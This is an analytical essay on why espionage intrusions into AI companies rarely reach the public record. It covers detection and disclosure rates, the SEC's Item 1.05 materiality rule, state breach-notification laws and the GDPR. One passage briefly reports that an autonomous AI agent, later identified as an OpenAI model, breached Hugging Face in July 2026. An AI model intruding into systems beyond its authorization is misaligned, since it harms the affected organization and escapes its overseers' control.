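# The gap between detected and publicly disclosed intrusions, and what it hides about espionage against AI companies

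## From intrusion to public record: the steps and the terms

An intrusion is unauthorized access to an organization's computer systems, whether or not anyone notices it. Many organizations that discover one never tell the public. Disclosure laws mostly cover particular harms, such as the theft of customers' personal data, and companies make many of their reports to government agencies in confidence. Outside those requirements, disclosure is largely up to the company. The public therefore hears about fewer intrusions than victims detect, and victims detect only some of those that occur. These gaps matter most for espionage, where the intruder wants to copy information without being noticed.

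Companies that develop advanced AI are an obvious target. Their most valuable files are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, likens the threats to AI laboratories to those facing defense contractors and lists states among the parties actively seeking access. Security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, at or just below level three on a five-level scale, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026), which relays Financial Times reporting.

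The public knows of very few intrusions by states into AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In February 2026, Google's threat analysts wrote in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) that they had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" groups, the industry's term for skilled and patient intruders who often work for a state. Such attacks may still have taken place without the analysts seeing them.

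Signs of interest are easier to find. The security company Proofpoint described a China-aligned group that posed as a former White House official and as an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts, as Stan reported in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, described a wave of attacks on the AI industry's software infrastructure, and Google's analysts tied one of the largest to hackers linked to North Korea. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused Chinese firms of distillation, which here means copying the abilities of US models by sending them millions of requests. The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of this. They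 call the access unauthorized, but the requests went through services that the US companies sell and not into their internal systems, so they are evidence of motive and should not be counted as intrusions.

A short public list of intrusions could mean that states seldom break into AI companies, that the companies fail to notice the break-ins, or that they notice but don't disclose them. Any mixture of the three would produce the same list.

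### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency wants an American AI company's unpublished training methods. One of its officers sends an engineer a message that seems to come from a colleague, obtains the engineer's login, and copies several hundred research files over the next few weeks. At this point only the agency knows about the theft, which disrupted no services, involved no customer data, and came with no demand for money.

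The company has detected the intrusion once it knows of it, whether through its own monitoring or because an outsider told it. Neither is certain to happen. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned security firm's 2025 investigations, reports that victims saw the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outside party in 34%, and heard from the attacker in 14%. Word from the attacker is typical of extortion. In ransomware cases, where criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, the attackers gave notice 44% of the time. A spy has no reason to notify the victim, which leaves only the other two routes to detection. The spy in this example is also using a genuine login, and the downloads may look like an engineer's ordinary work.

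Even when espionage is detected, it tends to be detected late. The median dwell time (the time an intruder spends inside a network before discovery) was 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases, compared with 14 days across all its cases. The 122-day median excludes spies who were never caught, and their stays may well be longer.

An outsider may learn of an intrusion before the victim does. The blogger Dissent (2015), in *One More Reason for Companies to Report Data Breaches*, quotes Judith Germano's observation that the government often informs a company of a breach. The FBI might, for instance, find stolen research files on a server it is watching for another reason. Private companies can also find out first. The Express Tribune reported that Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a hacking campaign against about 30 organizations and had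 breached a small number of them. Until the outsider tells the victim, the victim has not detected the intrusion.

The next step is escalation, when an analyst on the company's security team sees an alert about unusual downloads and decides whether to pass it upward. If the analyst attributes the downloads to an engineer working late and closes the alert, the company still does not know about the intrusion, even though its analyst saw evidence of it. If the analyst escalates the alert, executives and lawyers decide how far to investigate and who may be told. They may inform many people inside the company without telling the public. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that OpenAI told its staff and board about a breach in 2023 but did not disclose it publicly.

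The investigators then try to establish what the spy took, but they may not be able to. In Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, stealthy malware that gives intruders a way back in, the average dwell time was 393 days, while organizations commonly keep system logs for 90 days. By the time a company in that position starts looking, it has already deleted the record of how the intruder got in, and perhaps of what they copied in the early months.

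The lawyers use whatever facts are available to decide whether the company has a legal duty to report the intrusion. Each rule has a trigger, the fact that makes an incident reportable under it, such as stolen personal data or a disrupted service. In the invented case, the research files contain no personal data and the service never went down. If the company's shares trade on a US exchange, the lawyers must also ask whether the incident is material, meaning substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor. Mandiant warns that a company unable to prove the limits of an intrusion may have to assume the worst case and disclose that. Gaps in the logs can put a company in that position, but they can also leave the lawyers with no evidence that any trigger applies. The lawyers might correctly conclude that the company owes nobody a notice, and the matter could end there.

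Suppose the executives call the FBI anyway, because they want help. They have now reported the intrusion. Reporting here means notifying a regulator, a security agency or a police force, often in confidence. A report can help other targets, because the agency may recognize the intruder's methods and warn them. But it adds nothing to the public record unless the agency or the company later publishes something.

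Public disclosure is a separate step, in which the victim, or someone else under a legal duty, makes the intrusion known to the general public. Press leaks should be counted separately because their reliability varies so much. For example, Albergotti (June 2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person for the claim that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Anthropic's Mythos model. A secondhand report of a suspicion does not establish that an intrusion took place, let alone that Anthropic had detected one.

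If the company in the example does go public, it may say only that an unauthorized party gained access to some internal documents. That would be a true and complete disclosure of an intrusion, but readers could not tell that a foreign service was responsible. Attribution, the judgment of who carried out an intrusion, often requires evidence from outside the victim's network, and it can come after the disclosure or never. When the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026, it did not know which model was responsible, and OpenAI did not identify its own models until days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The invented company may also have a firm private view about the spy and leave it out, in which case the public learns of the intrusion but not that it was espionage.

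Last, somebody has to enter the case in a database, and here much depends on how the compilers work. Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025), in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*, describe the main public collections:

- The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, with more than 9,000 US incidents from 2005 to 2019 in its free archive, gathers what organizations disclose under health-privacy rules and state breach laws. Stolen research files with no personal data in them would probably never reach it.
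- The VERIS Community Database depends on volunteers. It holds more than 10,000 records, of which about 3,000 carry a confidence rating of medium or high.
- A team at the University of Maryland searches websites every month and reviews the results by hand, and has more than 14,000 incidents. This is the likeliest home for the invented case, provided that some website covered it.

An incident recorded in one collection may be missing from another. *Merging Datasets of CyberSecurity Incidents for Fun and Insight*, which combined several such sources for 2005 to 2018, found that the databases overlap only partially. Researchers can also lose details when they pool the records. Guo and colleagues kept only the victim's name, the date and the type of incident. Their types were data breach, privacy violation, extortion or fraud, IT error, and other, none of which distinguishes espionage from ordinary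 theft.

### What incident databases leave out

Guo and colleagues credit Romanosky (2016), *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents*, with the account researchers now use of how incident data are produced, in which someone has to detect, report and record an event before it can appear in a dataset. Romanosky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, studied about 12,000 events that the data company Advisen had collected from news sites, legal databases and freedom-of-information requests. Presenting the study at a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) conference in January 2016, Romanosky said, according to the FTC's transcript, that the data contained no undetected events and no events that firms had kept to themselves, and that firms do not always have to disclose. The slides, in the FTC's *Economics of Privacy & Security*, show the process as a series of forks: detected or not, disclosed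 or not, recorded or not.

"Reporting" in Guo and colleagues' summary and "disclosed" on Romanosky's slides both refer to the step of making an incident public. A confidential notice to the FBI is also a report, both in everyday speech and in the sense defined above, but it doesn't bring the incident any closer to inclusion in Advisen's files.

Public databases therefore miss both the intrusions that victims never detected and those that victims detected but did not disclose. (They also miss some disclosed incidents that no compiler picked up, but a more thorough search can recover those.) Guo and colleagues regard detection as a technical problem, because the consequences of many incidents are not immediately tangible. They cite an IBM survey in which the average breach took more than 200 days to detect. They regard disclosure as largely a regulatory problem, since a company has little to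 gain from sending customers and investors a bad signal. Citing work by Kesan and Zhang, they note that the number of recorded US data breaches grew substantially after states began to pass notification laws. Such a law can lead companies to disclose the intrusions they detect, but it does not directly help them detect more.

Some types of incident are probably omitted more often than others. Romanosky grouped theft of intellectual property with attacks that disable a company's systems, in a category called security incidents, and found far fewer of these than data breaches involving personal information. Attackers' choices may explain some of the difference, and breach laws presumably explain some too, because they lead companies to disclose thefts of personal data but not thefts of research.

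### The basic relation

A short formula ties the steps together. For a given kind of intrusion, in a given population of organizations over a given period, let N be the number of intrusions that take place. The detection rate, d, is the share of them that the victims detect. The disclosure rate, s, is the share of the detected intrusions that become public within a stated time. The public count, K, is then

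K = N × d × s

The number of publicly known intrusions (K) equals the number that happened, times the share that victims detected (d), times the share of detected intrusions that became public (s). If spies broke into companies 50 times, victims detected 20 of the intrusions, and 2 of those 20 became public, then d is 0.4, s is 0.1, and K is 50 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2. The 48 hidden intrusions include 30 that victims never detected and 18 that they detected but that never became public.

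The relation holds by definition, even if detection and disclosure are not independent, because s is a share of detected intrusions only. Outsiders can usually observe only K. No one can look up N, and Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* describes the absence of reliable outcome metrics as a critical blind spot of US cybersecurity policy. Romanosky faced the same problem when the count of security incidents in the Advisen data began to climb faster. Knowing of no change in the disclosure rules, Romanosky suggested that firms were suffering more attacks, provided that detection and reporting had stayed the same. A rise in either d or s would have raised K with no change in N.

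Both rates are specific to a kind of intrusion, so a figure for ransomware, where attackers tend to reveal themselves, is of little use for estimating espionage. An act of espionage that a company discloses without saying who did it is public, so it counts toward K for espionage, but nobody compiling a list of known espionage cases would think to include it. Such a list will usually contain fewer cases than K. If K includes cases leaked to the press, s must include them too.

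A count of intrusions for a recent year is provisional and can keep rising long after the spies have left. In the espionage cases that Mandiant saw, the median time before discovery was 122 days, so some intrusions that began in the second half of a year will still be undetected when the year ends, and any disclosure will come later.

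## The SEC rule: how materiality decides what investors are told

The lawyers in the invented case had to ask whether the theft of several hundred research files was material. They had to ask because of a rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies with publicly traded shares must tell investors. The commissioners adopted the rule in July 2023 by three votes to two, according to Mintz's *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Rules for Public Companies* (2023). Since 18 December 2023, most public companies have had to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form they use to announce important events between their regular reports. SEC guidance from 2011 and 2018 had explained how older disclosure rules might apply to intrusions, but none of those rules mentioned intrusions explicitly.

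The rule is meant for investors, so a company applying it asks how an intrusion affects its own shareholders. A theft of training methods might matter far more to national security or to other AI companies, but those effects do not by themselves oblige the victim to file.

### Who must disclose, and what counts as an incident

The SEC (2023) estimated that its rule would affect about 7,300 companies that file on domestic forms and 1,174 foreign ones. The rule applies to companies whose securities trade on a US exchange, and to some others with enough assets and shareholders that they must register with the SEC. Smaller companies got about six extra months to prepare, but no exemption. Most foreign companies need only pass on to US investors what they have already disclosed elsewhere about a material incident.

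A privately held AI developer has no duty under the rule, whatever its valuation, until it registers securities with the SEC. When a public company owns an AI lab, as Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, the parent judges whether an intrusion is material to the company as a whole.

The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related ones, that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a company's information systems or the information in them. A spy who copies files jeopardizes their confidentiality even if every system keeps running. The definition also covers accidents, and it extends to systems the company uses but does not own, such as a cloud provider's servers. Many commenters asked the SEC to limit the definition to incidents that caused actual harm, but the SEC declined.

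The words "series of related" replaced a stricter proposal, which would have required companies to disclose small incidents that became material when added together. One supporter had pointed to skilled intruders who steal intellectual property gradually. The SEC dropped the proposal after companies objected that they experience too many minor events to track. Under the final rule, a company must still treat repeated thefts by the same spy as a single incident, but it can do so only if it recognizes that they are related.

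Investors learn about few of the incidents that meet this definition, because a company has no duty to disclose an incident until it determines that the incident is material.

### The materiality test

For cybersecurity, the SEC used the general materiality test from Supreme Court cases such as *TSC Industries v. Northway* and *Basic v. Levinson* rather than writing a special one. Under that test, information is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor or if it would significantly change the total mix of information available. The SEC also repeated the courts' instruction to resolve doubts in favor of investors.

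Some commenters wanted a numerical threshold instead, such as a loss above a set percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because some serious harms are hard to quantify. It told companies to consider damage to their reputation, competitiveness, and relationships with customers and suppliers, and the possibility of lawsuits or government investigations.

The SEC also wrote in the release that a company that loses intellectual property may suffer no immediate harm but may foresee harm as the information is sold to others, so it can determine that the incident is material before the harm occurs. A company that knows an intruder has reached its "crown jewels" may know enough to decide that the incident is material, the SEC added, even if the investigation is unfinished. This gives the AI company in the invented case a good reason to disclose. If its unpublished training methods keep it ahead of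 its competitors, a reasonable investor would want to know that somebody else has them.

The SEC's example fits a thief who sells the information better than it fits a spy. An intelligence agency might keep the files for its own analysts, or give them to a domestic company that never competes with the victim for customers. The victim's executives would have to predict how a foreign government will use files they may be unable to prove it has, and they could conclude in good faith that harm to shareholders is unlikely.

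### Why a larger company can stay silent about the same theft

For events that may or may not happen, the Supreme Court said in *Basic* that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its size. A simplified version of the calculation is:

expected loss as a share of the company's value = p × L / V

Here p is the probability that the theft causes harm, L is the loss in dollars if it does, and V is the company's market value. Suppose the executives see a 10% chance that a rival will use the stolen research to take $10 billion of their company's value. The expected loss is $1 billion, which is 2% of the value of a $50 billion company but only about 0.03% of the value of a $3 trillion company.

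The SEC's release cites a study which found that companies' shares fell by an average of 0.84% more than expected in the three days after they announced cyberattacks. A fall of that size would cost the $50 billion company $420 million and the $3 trillion company about $25 billion. The expected loss from the stolen research is more than twice the $420 million but about 4% of the $25 billion. An executive at the larger company could reasonably say that investors would hardly notice the theft, although the study's average is not a legal threshold.

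The calculation assumes that the research is worth the same to both companies. If most of the larger company's value depends on the stolen research, L is much larger too, and the advantage of size shrinks or disappears. This advantage is greatest at a company that also has large, profitable businesses outside AI research, such as advertising or cloud computing.

The SEC requires companies to consider qualitative factors as well as financial figures, so a large company may have to disclose a theft even when the financial loss is small for its size. But weighing those factors takes a lot of judgment. A company with several research programs can argue that it remains competitive after losing the secrets of one of them, and outsiders who don't know about the theft cannot dispute this.

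### The deadline runs from the decision

A company has four business days to file, counted from when it determines that an incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident. If the AI company discovers the spy in early March, investigates for six weeks, and decides on a Monday in April that the theft is material, it must file by that Friday. If it decides that the theft is not material, the rule does not require it to file.

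The company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it, but the rule sets no maximum number of days. The SEC had proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but commenters worried that companies would have to reach conclusions with too little information. The SEC's release gives examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing the board committee meeting to decide the matter, or changing internal procedures to allow more time to assess an incident.

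The companies that have filed were mostly quick. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first 26 companies to use Item 1.05, found a median of 4.5 business days between detection and disclosure. In 2021, companies took a median of 56 days to disclose a breach after discovering it, according to data cited in the SEC's release. But the two figures cover different sets of incidents. About two-thirds of the companies in Debevoise's review reported disrupted operations, which customers often notice. A theft of documents that disrupts nothing puts much less pressure on a company to decide quickly. The review also could not include companies that investigated an incident and decided not to file.

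The SEC specified that warning other companies or government agencies about an intrusion does not in itself mean that a company has decided the intrusion is material. The AI company could therefore call the FBI on the first day without starting the four-day period.

### Delay for national security or public safety

The rule lets a company postpone a required filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. Other agencies that want a delay, such as the FBI or the Defense Department, have to ask the Attorney General.

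The first delay can last up to 30 days from the date the filing was due. The Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more days and, in extraordinary circumstances, by a final 60 on national security grounds only. This allows a total of 120 days, and any further delay requires an SEC order. F5, which makes networking equipment, used the procedure in 2025 before disclosing an intrusion by a state.

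This procedure can explain only a small part of why the public hears so little about espionage. It delays disclosure of incidents that companies have already judged material, usually by weeks or months. A company that judges a theft immaterial can keep quiet about it indefinitely without anyone's permission.

### What a filing must say

A company filing under Item 1.05 must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. The SEC had proposed to require more, including when the company discovered the incident, whether it was ongoing, and whether anyone had stolen or altered data. It dropped these requirements after commenters warned that detailed disclosures could help attackers. Some commenters had asked for a specific duty to disclose losses of intellectual property, but the SEC let companies decide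 whether such losses were material enough to mention.

Item 1.05 does not require companies to say who was responsible for an incident. A company can leave out technical details of its systems and its response if disclosing them would hinder its handling of the incident. If it does not yet have some of the required information, it must say so in the filing and amend it within four business days of obtaining the information. Half of the 26 companies that Debevoise reviewed filed amendments.

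Public companies must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, and say whether those risks, including any from past incidents, have materially affected them or are reasonably likely to. They do not have to list every intrusion from the year, because the test is again materiality.

### From Item 1.05 to Item 8.01

In the first months of the rule, many companies used Item 1.05 to report incidents that they did not consider material or had not finished assessing, perhaps to avoid being accused of filing late. This led to a series of filings under the heading "Material Cybersecurity Incidents" in which companies told investors that the incident had not had a material impact on their finances.

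In May 2024, the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings encouraged companies to reserve Item 1.05 for incidents they had determined to be material (Gerding, 2024, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*). He suggested that they disclose other incidents under a different item, such as Item 8.01, which is voluntary and covers "other events." If a company later finds such an incident material, it must then file under Item 1.05 within four business days. Gerding wrote that he did not want to discourage voluntary disclosure, and the statement has no legal force.

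Companies changed their behavior anyway. Debevoise counted 17 companies that filed under Item 1.05 before the statement and nine more between then and the end of 2024. In 2024, six companies used Item 8.01 before the statement and 28 did after it. The change probably made Item 1.05 more informative, but it also moved many disclosures from a mandatory heading to an optional one. In August 2026, for example, Levi Strauss used Item 8.01 to report that an intruder had got into three employees' computers and copied corporate information. The SEC rule would not have required a company that judged a similar theft immaterial to file anything.

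SEC staff also wrote to companies about their filings. In July 2024, AT&T reported under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen phone and text-message records covering nearly all its customers, but said it had not yet determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to materially affect its finances. The staff questioned its use of Item 1.05 and rejected its view that an incident could be material without having any material impacts to disclose.

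Executives whose company lost its best research to espionage might think the loss was important to investors but be unable to name a consequence. Gerding's statement allows a company to file before it knows the impact, if the incident is significant enough, and to add the impact later. But the company would still have to expect an eventual impact to report.

*An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting*, from the law firm Hunton, concluded that the SEC staff had set a relatively high bar for Item 1.05. Even before Gerding's statement, the securities lawyer Dave Lynn (2024) was telling companies to use Item 1.05 only when they had to, because a filing was likely to attract regulators and lawsuits.

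### How many companies have filed

Several law firms have counted the filings. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) covers the period from April 2024. Wilson Sonsini counted individual filings, and about a third of the companies in its analysis had filed more than once about the same incident, according to the summary in Morrison's *Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (2025). The most recent figures are from Debevoise's May 2026 update, reported by ComplianceHub.wiki (2026).

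| Count | Period | What it counts | Item 1.05 | Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debevoise | December 2023 to end of 2024 | Companies | 26 | 34 |
| Morrison | December 2023 to January 2025 | Filings | About 41 | About 34 |
| Greenberg Traurig | April 2024 to February 2025 | Companies | 15 | 26 |
| ComplianceHub.wiki | December 2023 to May 2026 | Companies | 29 | 50 |

Five companies in the last row filed under both items, so the row covers 74 companies. If Debevoise counted the same way throughout, the figure of 29 means that only three more companies used Item 1.05 in the almost 17 months after 2024, compared with 26 in the first year or so. Such a steep drop may partly reflect a change in how the firm counted.

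The SEC had expected many more filings. When it estimated the rule's paperwork, it assumed 200 Form 8-K filings a year under Item 1.05, up from 35 filings that reported material incidents in 2022. At that rate, companies would have made about 217 filings in the 13 months that Wilson Sonsini studied, but they made about 41, including repeat filings. Over the 29 months to May 2026, the same rate would have produced more than 480 filings. Even if the true number of companies were twice the 29 counted, and each had filed twice, the total would be about 116.

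The estimate of 200 was rough, and the SEC kept it from the original proposal even after narrowing the rule. The low count is therefore weak evidence that companies are breaking the rule. Few incidents may be material, and one commenter on the proposal cited a 2022 study which found that fewer than 1% of breaches were material. But the counts do show that the rule closes little of the disclosure gap. If companies detect many intrusions and judge almost all of them immaterial, the disclosure rate (s) can stay very low while every company complies.

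State espionage is rarer still in these filings. Only six of the first 26 companies to use Item 1.05 said anything about who the attacker might be, according to Debevoise. Three initially suggested a state, but one of them later amended its filing to say the attacker was a criminal group. The other two named Midnight Blizzard, also known as Cozy Bear, which the US government links to Russian foreign intelligence. So in about a year, two companies used the mandatory item to tell investors of a suspected state intrusion. Others may have had suspicions they didn't disclose, since the rule did not require it.

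### Enforcement

According to ComplianceHub.wiki, the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing by May 2026. The rule also limits the penalties. Failing to file under Item 1.05 does not on its own violate the SEC's main antifraud rule, and a company that files late keeps the right to use a simplified form to sell new securities. The SEC can still take action over the missing report.

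The agency has penalized companies for what they said about earlier incidents. Flagstar, a bank, disclosed an attack under Item 8.01 in January 2021 and said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information. According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken sensitive customer data, including Social Security numbers. Flagstar paid $3.5 million in December 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. Two months earlier, the SEC had settled with four technology companies over their disclosures about the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders used SolarWinds' software to reach its customers. Two of the five commissioners dissented from those settlements.

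The SEC's most ambitious case was against SolarWinds itself and its head of information security. One claim was that the company's weak cybersecurity violated a law on internal accounting controls. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 and rejected that claim, reasoning that accounting controls are meant to keep financial information accurate. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

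Misleading disclosures have led to penalties, but the SEC has trouble even finding a doubtful judgment that an incident was immaterial, because the company has published nothing to examine. A company that knows of a theft outsiders haven't detected could conclude from this record that it is less likely to be penalized if it judges the theft immaterial and doesn't disclose it.

### The dispute over repeal

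In May 2025, the American Bankers Association and four other financial industry groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. They argued that early public disclosure interferes with a company's response and with law enforcement, and that it undercuts laws that have companies report incidents to the government confidentially. They also said that the two kinds of filing confused investors, and that ransomware gangs were using the disclosure requirement to pressure victims.

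Commenters had made some of these arguments before the SEC adopted the rule. Industry groups warned that a filing could reveal to attackers that a company had discovered them while intelligence agencies still wanted to keep the discovery secret. The concern is serious in espionage cases, where investigators may want to watch an intruder before removing them. The SEC accepted that some risk remained, but noted that companies need not publish technical details and that the Attorney General can grant a delay. The banking groups consider the delay procedure too narrow and complicated to solve the problem.

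One argument for the rule, noted by the SEC, is that managers may withhold information they expect to lower the share price. Until they release it, investors pay the wrong price for the shares, and insiders or the attackers can profit by trading on what they know. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee supported mandatory incident disclosure. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, compared losing millions of files to losing a factory in a fire, since either could be material to investors (quoted in Cooley PubCo, 2023). The comparison works less well for espionage, because a company whose files have been copied still has the originals and can keep working.

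The SEC also argued that a mandatory rule lets investors learn something when a company files nothing. They can generally infer that the company has not known of a material incident for more than four business days. This inference is only as reliable as the company's judgment of materiality, and it doesn't cover incidents that the company considered immaterial.

Commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the rule. She complained, in a statement quoted in *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements for Public Issuers*, that the SEC had abandoned financial materiality as its standard without setting any other clear limit. A purely financial standard would be easier to apply, but it would remove the strongest reason for a very large company to disclose a theft of research, which is that the theft may damage its competitive position before it affects its accounts.

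The SEC's leadership has since become more skeptical of broad disclosure rules. In January 2026, its chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of Regulation S-K, the main body of rules on what public companies must disclose, because he thought it often required immaterial information (Debevoise, 2026). The SEC's large proposal of November 2026 was about executive pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). Item 1.05 was still in force when Debevoise updated its tracker in May 2026. It is part of Form 8-K but takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from Regulation S-K, so the review could affect it even if the SEC never acts on the banks' petition.

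## State breach laws and the GDPR: personal data as the trigger

State breach-notification laws require companies, private as well as public, to disclose the theft of certain kinds of personal information, even if the loss is too small to interest investors. California enacted the first in 2002, and Alabama became the last state to adopt one in 2018. The laws were originally meant to warn people about identity theft and financial fraud, according to Digital Watch's *IAPP updates US state breach notification resource as legal differences persist*, which summarizes an analysis by an association of privacy professionals. They therefore cover little of what a foreign intelligence agency would want from an AI company.

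### How California's law works

California's statute covers anyone who does business in the state and owns or licenses computerized data that includes personal information. In the text published by FindLaw, personal information means a person's name together with at least one of the following:

- a Social Security, passport, driver's license or similar government number
- a financial account or card number, with any code needed to use it
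- medical or health insurance information
- genetic data, or biometric data used to confirm someone's identity
- data from automated license-plate readers

A username or email address also counts, even without a name, if the intruder gets the password or security answer that goes with it.

The statute defines a breach as the "unauthorized acquisition" of data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. A company must give notice even if it only reasonably believes that an intruder took the data. If the data was encrypted, the company owes no notice unless the intruder also took the key and could use it to read the data. An intruder who signs in as an employee may see the files already decrypted, in which case the company must still give notice.

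The company must notify each affected Californian. Since 1 January 2026 it has had to do so within 30 days of discovering the breach (IAPP, *US State Breach Notification Chart*). The company may take longer if it needs to accommodate law enforcement or determine the scope of the breach (Data Protection Report, *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement*, 2025). An investigation into months of espionage could easily outlast the 30 days. If the company has to notify more than 500 Californians, it must also send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying them. The attorney general posts these samples online with the organization's name, the dates of the breach and the date of the report.

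Before 2026, California's statute required notice only "without unreasonable delay". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 446* (2025), an analysis of the bill that added the deadlines, counted more than 240 breaches reported to the attorney general in the first half of 2025, many of them more than a year after the intruder first reached the data. Only about 10% of California notices from 2020 to 2025 would have met a 30-day deadline, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026). But that figure seems to count from the date of the breach, whereas the legal deadline runs from discovery, so slow detection probably explains part of the delay.

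### Which notices the public can read

A company can comply with California's law without the public learning of a breach. If a spy copied the personnel records of 400 Californians, the company would have to write to all 400 but would not have to notify the attorney general. The public would learn of the breach only if somebody shared a letter or another state published a report. Indiana, for example, requires companies to report breaches that affect even one resident.

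These thresholds strongly affect what the states publish. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that only 7% of the breaches on Indiana's list affected more than 500 state residents. The figure was 90% for Washington, which sets its threshold at 500.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts 36 states that require companies to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 that publish the reports in searchable form, so at least 15 collect reports without making them easily available. As of June 2023, Avanzi and colleagues listed 17 states that published: California, Delaware, Hawaii, Indiana, Iowa, Maine, Maryland, Montana, New Hampshire, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Oregon, Texas, Vermont, Washington and Wisconsin. Some post the notification letters. Others, including Indiana, give only basic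 facts such as the company's name, the dates and the number of people affected.

### The risk-of-harm test

About 30 state laws let a company skip the notice if the breach is unlikely to harm the people whose data the intruder took. Alabama requires notice only if the likely harm is "substantial", and Arizona only if it is substantial economic loss. In Florida, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the company investigates, consults law enforcement, and decides whether identity theft or other financial harm is likely. It must put that decision in writing and send it to the state within 30 days. In Alaska, too, a company that relies on the exception must notify the attorney general.

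The breached company makes this judgment, and it can argue for silence more easily after espionage than after ordinary crime. A criminal who steals Social Security numbers probably plans fraud, but an intelligence agency may want personnel records to recruit or track employees, which could harm them badly without costing them money. Executives in Florida or Arizona who were confident that a spy was responsible could reasonably conclude that financial harm was unlikely and decide not to tell the employees.

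An AI company with most of its staff in California has less room to do this, because California has no harm test. Neither do Georgia, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, North Dakota or Texas. According to Digital Watch, some companies with people in several states notify everyone when in doubt, while others notify only where the law clearly requires it.

### Why stolen research triggers nothing

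Source code, research notes and model weights are not on California's list, which is one of the broader ones. In the invented case, the stolen research files contained no personal data of the listed kinds, so the company owes no notice for them. The engineer's stolen login probably does not require notice either. A username with its password is on the list, but the statute concerns data that a business maintains, and the spy tricked the engineer into handing the login over. The case for notice would be much stronger if the spy had copied a company database of readable passwords.

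Few companies are likely to fill this gap voluntarily. When Australia replaced a voluntary scheme for reporting data breaches with a mandatory one, notifications rose by 712% in a year, according to figures that Avanzi and colleagues cite.

Suppose the spy also copied a personnel folder containing the passport numbers of 600 employees in California. The company must notify all of them in writing and send the attorney general a sample of the notice. The notice must list the types of personal information involved, give the date of the breach if the company can determine it, and describe the incident in general terms. The company does not have to mention the research files or say who it thinks took them. It could truthfully write that an unauthorized party had accessed a file server holding employee records.

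On the attorney general's website, the case would look like any other theft of employee data, and the theft of the research would be missing from the public record. The notice must also state whether a law enforcement investigation delayed it. A delay might be a clue, but police investigate ordinary thefts too.

Whether an intrusion leads to a notice depends heavily on chance. If the personnel folder had been on a different server, or if the company had encrypted it and kept the key safe, the same espionage operation would have produced no notice.

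### The GDPR: many reports, little publication

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has a broader trigger. It covers any information about an identifiable person, and unauthorized access to that information can count as a breach. If the company in the example had researchers in Paris, the stolen files would probably contain personal data under the GDPR because they included the researchers' names.

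Whether the company must tell anyone depends on the risk to those people. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*, describe three levels:

- If the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, the company notifies nobody but must keep a record of what happened.
- Otherwise, it must notify the national data-protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It can send further details later.
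- If the risk to people is high, it must notify them as well. The authority can order it to do so if it decides not to.

A researcher's name on a stolen document, especially a name that already appears on published papers, exposes that person to little risk. The company could record the theft and go no further. Failing to keep the record can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, but the record is for the authority to inspect, not the public. The theft of model weights raises a harder question, because a model can memorize details about people from its training data. Even if that made the weights personal data, the company would still be assessing the danger to those people and not the value of what it had lost. (Other EU rules do treat the theft of trade secrets as a trigger for some companies.)

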